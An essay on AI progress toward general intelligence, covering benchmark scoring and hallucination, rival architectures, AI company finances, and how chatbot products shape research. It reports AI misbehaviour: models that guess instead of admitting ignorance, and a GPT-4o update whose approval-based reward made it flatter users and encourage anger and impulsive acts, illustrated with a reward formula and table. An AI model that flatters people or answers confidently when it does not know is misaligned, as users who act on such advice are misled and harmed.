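Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that has the same knowledge but admits ignorance. The multiple-choice part of the bar exam works the same way, since it doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

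Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t on each test and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 60% confidence in its answer would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know" instead.

A score that counts only correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. OpenAI reported that on a test of obscure facts, its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Ranking the two by correct answers would put o4-mini first, but a lawyer would be much safer with the newer model.

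Kalai and colleagues don't regard hallucination as inevitable, because a system can always decline to answer. They attribute it to training and testing, although their mathematics implies that a pretrained model will make errors if it must answer every question. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The proposed penalty works only if a model can estimate its own confidence, and new scoring rules can't help when it is confidently wrong. Courts were still recording invented citations in October 2026, but the filings were prepared with an unknown mix of old and new products.

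### Another transformer?

In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that researchers can still find a new architecture, or network design, that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older design that reads a text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look directly at every earlier piece, which makes it easier to train on a huge scale. Altman added that he would use AI to help look for such a breakthrough.

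Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, taking the remark as an admission that AGI requires a breakthrough beyond scaling. He noted that Altman had mocked his similar argument in 2022 and had said, 14 months before the remark, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He counted Altman among several technology leaders who were losing faith in pure scaling.

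In the passage Marcus quotes, Altman says that a much better architecture probably exists. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible without it. Someone could believe that the current design will lead to AGI and that a better one would do so sooner or more cheaply. Still, Altman's tone had changed since his earlier claim, and Marcus is right that Altman didn't say he had found the new design.

The remark also counts more against transformers than against language models. Researchers built language models on LSTMs before the transformer existed, and the new design changed how the network processed text but kept the task of predicting the next piece. A future architecture could do the same. Marcus's objection to scaling the present design and Brockman's bet on language models would then both have been right.

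Ilya Sutskever has also broken with pure scaling. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He didn't rule out neural networks or further use of large computers.

Recent history gives some reason to doubt that the architecture is the main obstacle. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. But their comparison starts after the transformer was introduced in 2017, so it doesn't include an architectural change as large as the one Altman has in mind.

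O'Neill thinks the smooth curves of AI progress can be misleading. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, but only because engineers kept inventing new techniques when old ones reached their limits. Reinforcement learning similarly kept language models improving when the returns from pretraining began to shrink. If the next step requires an equally new idea, he isn't sure that language models could find it, however many copies a company runs.

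Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities. Programs can check many results in AI research, so he thinks models will become good at it before most other jobs and will then help to supply the abilities they lack. O'Neill replies that such research improves a measure somebody has already chosen. Nobody was optimising a measure when OpenAI's Alec Radford turned to predicting text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. In November, METR found that models designed no useful new tests for AI systems, which fits O'Neill's doubt better than Patel's forecast.

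## Does building chatbot products help or hinder progress towards general intelligence?

A chatbot is only one use of a language model. OpenAI had GPT-3 for more than two years before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in that time other companies paid to use the model in their own software. Selling a chatbot brings in money and lets a company see how people use its model, but it also gives the company reasons to please its customers and to direct its research towards whatever they will pay for.

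Whether chatbots help progress towards AGI is therefore a separate question from whether language models can lead to it. Someone who expects AGI to come from language models could still think that chatbots delay it, and someone who thinks language models will never lead to AGI could still hope that chatbot revenue will pay for whatever replaces them.

### Paying for computing power

Anthropic's revenue is easier to establish than OpenAI's, because a company must file its accounts with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its latest figures on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue in all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's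 *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed its own documents confidentially in June and may go public in 2027. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A report in August had put it at over $40 billion. Growth that fast in seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the newer figure is uncertain.

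Much of this money is spent on computing. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue for the period. The total covers training new models and running existing ones for customers, so it doesn't show how much went to research.

Sam Altman expects OpenAI's income from running models to pay for training them. But Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can pay only if sales keep growing or investors keep lending, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth has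 already slowed. Sales therefore help fund research partly because they lead investors to expect more sales.

A company can also raise this money without a hugely popular chatbot. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, about 250 of which each brought in at least $10 million over the past year. Yet its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, roughly what Axios reported for OpenAI. ChatGPT may still have helped Anthropic indirectly by convincing businesses and investors that language models were worth paying for.

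### What a company learns from its users

OpenAI has long defended releasing its models gradually. In 2019 it published GPT-2 over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems lets a company learn from experience and gives society time to adapt. This is mainly an argument about safety, but the failures that users find can also show researchers what to work on.

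Greg Brockman linked products to progress more directly in April 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that the technology had moved beyond benchmarks and that OpenAI needed to see how people used it in their work to develop it further. The evidence from law gives him some support, because exam questions include all the relevant facts and so can't expose the weakness that appears when a café owner forgets to mention her text message.

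But a company can find many failures without releasing anything to the public. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures (it didn't reliably behave as intended). Staff can be demanding users too. Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers have taken up coding agents over the year, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Researchers who use the product benefit from it directly and notice its faults. This is a good reason to build coding agents, but not much of a reason to run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

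### Two products and too few computers

Products also compete with research for computing power. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Thompson (2026) and Brockman discussed whether having a billion users is a disadvantage. It might be, because answering each casual question uses computing power that researchers could have used.

In his April interview, Brockman said OpenAI had decided to narrow its range of products because of this shortage. Its top two priorities were a personal assistant that knows the user and works towards her goals, and an AI that can take on hard problems. He expected to run short of computing power even for those two. He denied that OpenAI was simply turning from consumers to businesses, and said the technology had become good enough in both areas to have a large effect soon. OpenAI continued its research on video generation,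 but for use in robotics.

Altman gave a less flattering account of the company in a 2026 podcast interview, reported in Chinese by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He said that the past year had been hard and that this was partly his fault. In early 2025 OpenAI was buying computing power on a huge scale and feared that its revenue wouldn't keep up. As a precaution, it started consumer and media products to use the chips if demand for its main business grew too slowly. Demand then grew faster than expected, and OpenAI cut back to selling AI and letting other companies build on it. Altman said that the original reasoning sounds absurd in hindsight.

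Brockman's account of why OpenAI had to choose between products is compatible with Altman's account of why it had so many. Altman's admission is unusually direct evidence that commercial worries can distract an AI company. However, he was talking about side products, and ChatGPT is harder to call a distraction because it brought in much of the money.

### When users reward flattery

John Schulman, who led the work on training from human ratings that produced ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview with Patel that post-training for chat is about producing "outputs that humans will like and find useful". People usually, but not always, like useful answers.

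Suppose the café owner tells a chatbot that she will refuse the builder's $40,000 because she is sure to win in court. A frank answer would warn her that a 60% chance of winning makes a trial worth only $35,000 on average. A flattering one would praise her for standing up for herself. If the developer combines a score for accuracy, q, with the share of users who approve, a, the reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

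where w is the weight on approval. With invented scores, the two answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy (q) | Approval (a) | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The frank answer scores higher when the weight on approval is below two thirds. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people and the accuracy score still has some weight.

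OpenAI ran into a similar problem on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

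*OpenAI will never build AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that ChatGPT even validated people who said they had harmed animals, and attributes this to training that maximises approval instead of truth. This explanation is too simple because approval was only one of several rewards, but the actual mechanism is much the same.

A model can become more flattering without losing any ability. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o could probably still have worked out the value of a trial if asked. The greater risk to progress is that a company chooses the wrong version of its model. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A company that relies on such user trials might reject a model that reasons better for being less agreeable.

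The incident also supports the argument for gradual release, because within days the public found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But crude flattery is easy to notice. If a chatbot gives the café owner confident, pleasant and wrong advice about her notice clause, she may press thumbs-up and only discover the mistake in court a year later.

### Did ChatGPT set AGI back?

The strongest version of the case against chatbots comes from François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, who said in 2024 that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still repeating the remark on TechRadar in October 2026. Chollet argued that excitement about language models had drawn money and talent away from other approaches, and that OpenAI's secrecy had led other leading laboratories to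 stop publishing their best research.

His complaint about secrecy has some support in the history of reasoning models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. These rivals might have started years earlier if OpenAI had published its first results, though secrecy evidently didn't hold them back for long once OpenAI had a product on the market. Open publication also hasn't ended altogether, since DeepSeek described its own method in detail in 2025.

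Goertzel (2023) made the claim about money before Chollet did, complaining in *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* that language models received immensely more funding and talent than approaches he considered more promising. He has worked on AGI for decades, and one of the neglected projects, OpenCog Hyperon, is his. He described chatbots as "barking up the wrong tree" because they recombine existing human knowledge and form no new knowledge from experience. He also predicted that developers could greatly reduce the nonsense chatbots produce without making them much more intelligent. Such a chatbot, he said, might do well in exams designed for people without having the understanding those exams are meant to test. He thought this kind of neural network could be one part of an AGI, but not the main part.

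In a 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), Gary Marcus called the belief that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet". He thinks the belief rests on the Eliza effect (named after a 1960s chatbot), the tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities. If he is right, investors have overestimated language models partly because the models can hold a conversation.

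However, the amount of money matters as well as the share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world spends $1 billion on AI research and $200 million of it goes to alternatives to language models. If a chatbot boom raises the total to $20 billion but cuts the alternatives' share from 20% to 2%, they receive $400 million, twice as much as before. Chollet's argument is stronger for talent, which is harder to expand than money, because a student who spends five years on language models can't spend those years on something else.

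Some of the money does go to other ideas. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have both founded companies to develop alternatives to current methods, and even companies with chatbots don't put all their effort into scaling. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that scaling makes up about half of the company's effort.

Goertzel expected the enthusiasm for language models to look "quaint and ridiculous" by the mid or late 2020s. So far the opposite has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because Alpoge was involved, the proof doesn't show what a model can do alone, but it is hard to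 describe a new proof like this as a rearrangement of what people already knew.

Chollet, too, has acknowledged progress since 2024. That December, when an early version of o3 did well on his puzzles, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. He wasn't retracting his claim about lost years, but o3 came from the company he had blamed for them, and money from ChatGPT presumably helped pay for it.

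Nobody can know how research would have gone since 2022 without ChatGPT, so "five to 10 years" is a guess. It assumes that some neglected approach would have got much further with the same support, and neither Chollet nor Goertzel has shown which one. Schulman's remark in the same blog post that "it's hard to know what we need" casts doubt on their claim, but also on any confident claim that the money went to the right place.

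### From chat to agents

Companies have moved well beyond plain chat since Goertzel wrote. For example, OpenAI's Pro subscription now includes Dots, an always-running agent, according to Mowshowitz. Developers can train agents on tasks whose results can be checked, where complimenting the user doesn't help.

Selling agents changes the commercial incentive too. A business that pays $10 million a year has good reason to measure how much work it gets for the money, whereas a casual user may return to the chatbot she likes. This answers much of the criticism about flattery for programming and mathematics, but less of it for Brockman's other product, the personal assistant. A leaked OpenAI document from 2025 described how such an assistant would compete for people's attention, according to The Decoder, and a company can win attention by pleasing people.

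Checkable tasks may also narrow research in a new way. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon, because otherwise they wouldn't bother to teach them to make PowerPoint slides or use Excel. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company that expected such a breakthrough in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today. But the same commercial reasoning supports Chollet's worry, since each new skill earns money at once, while research on learning from experience may earn nothing for years.

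Beren Millidge said in his discussion with Patel that this could lead to AI that is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but still falls short in the world outside. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already carries over to some extent beyond the training environment. Schulman sees signs of the same problem today. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, he said, "it doesn't make you 100X more productive".

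Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast that covers AI, considers the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have begun to study it by putting a real café and a real shop under AI managers, who handle staff, suppliers and official paperwork. A café's profit can be checked, but only after months of decisions, and it doesn't show which decisions were good.
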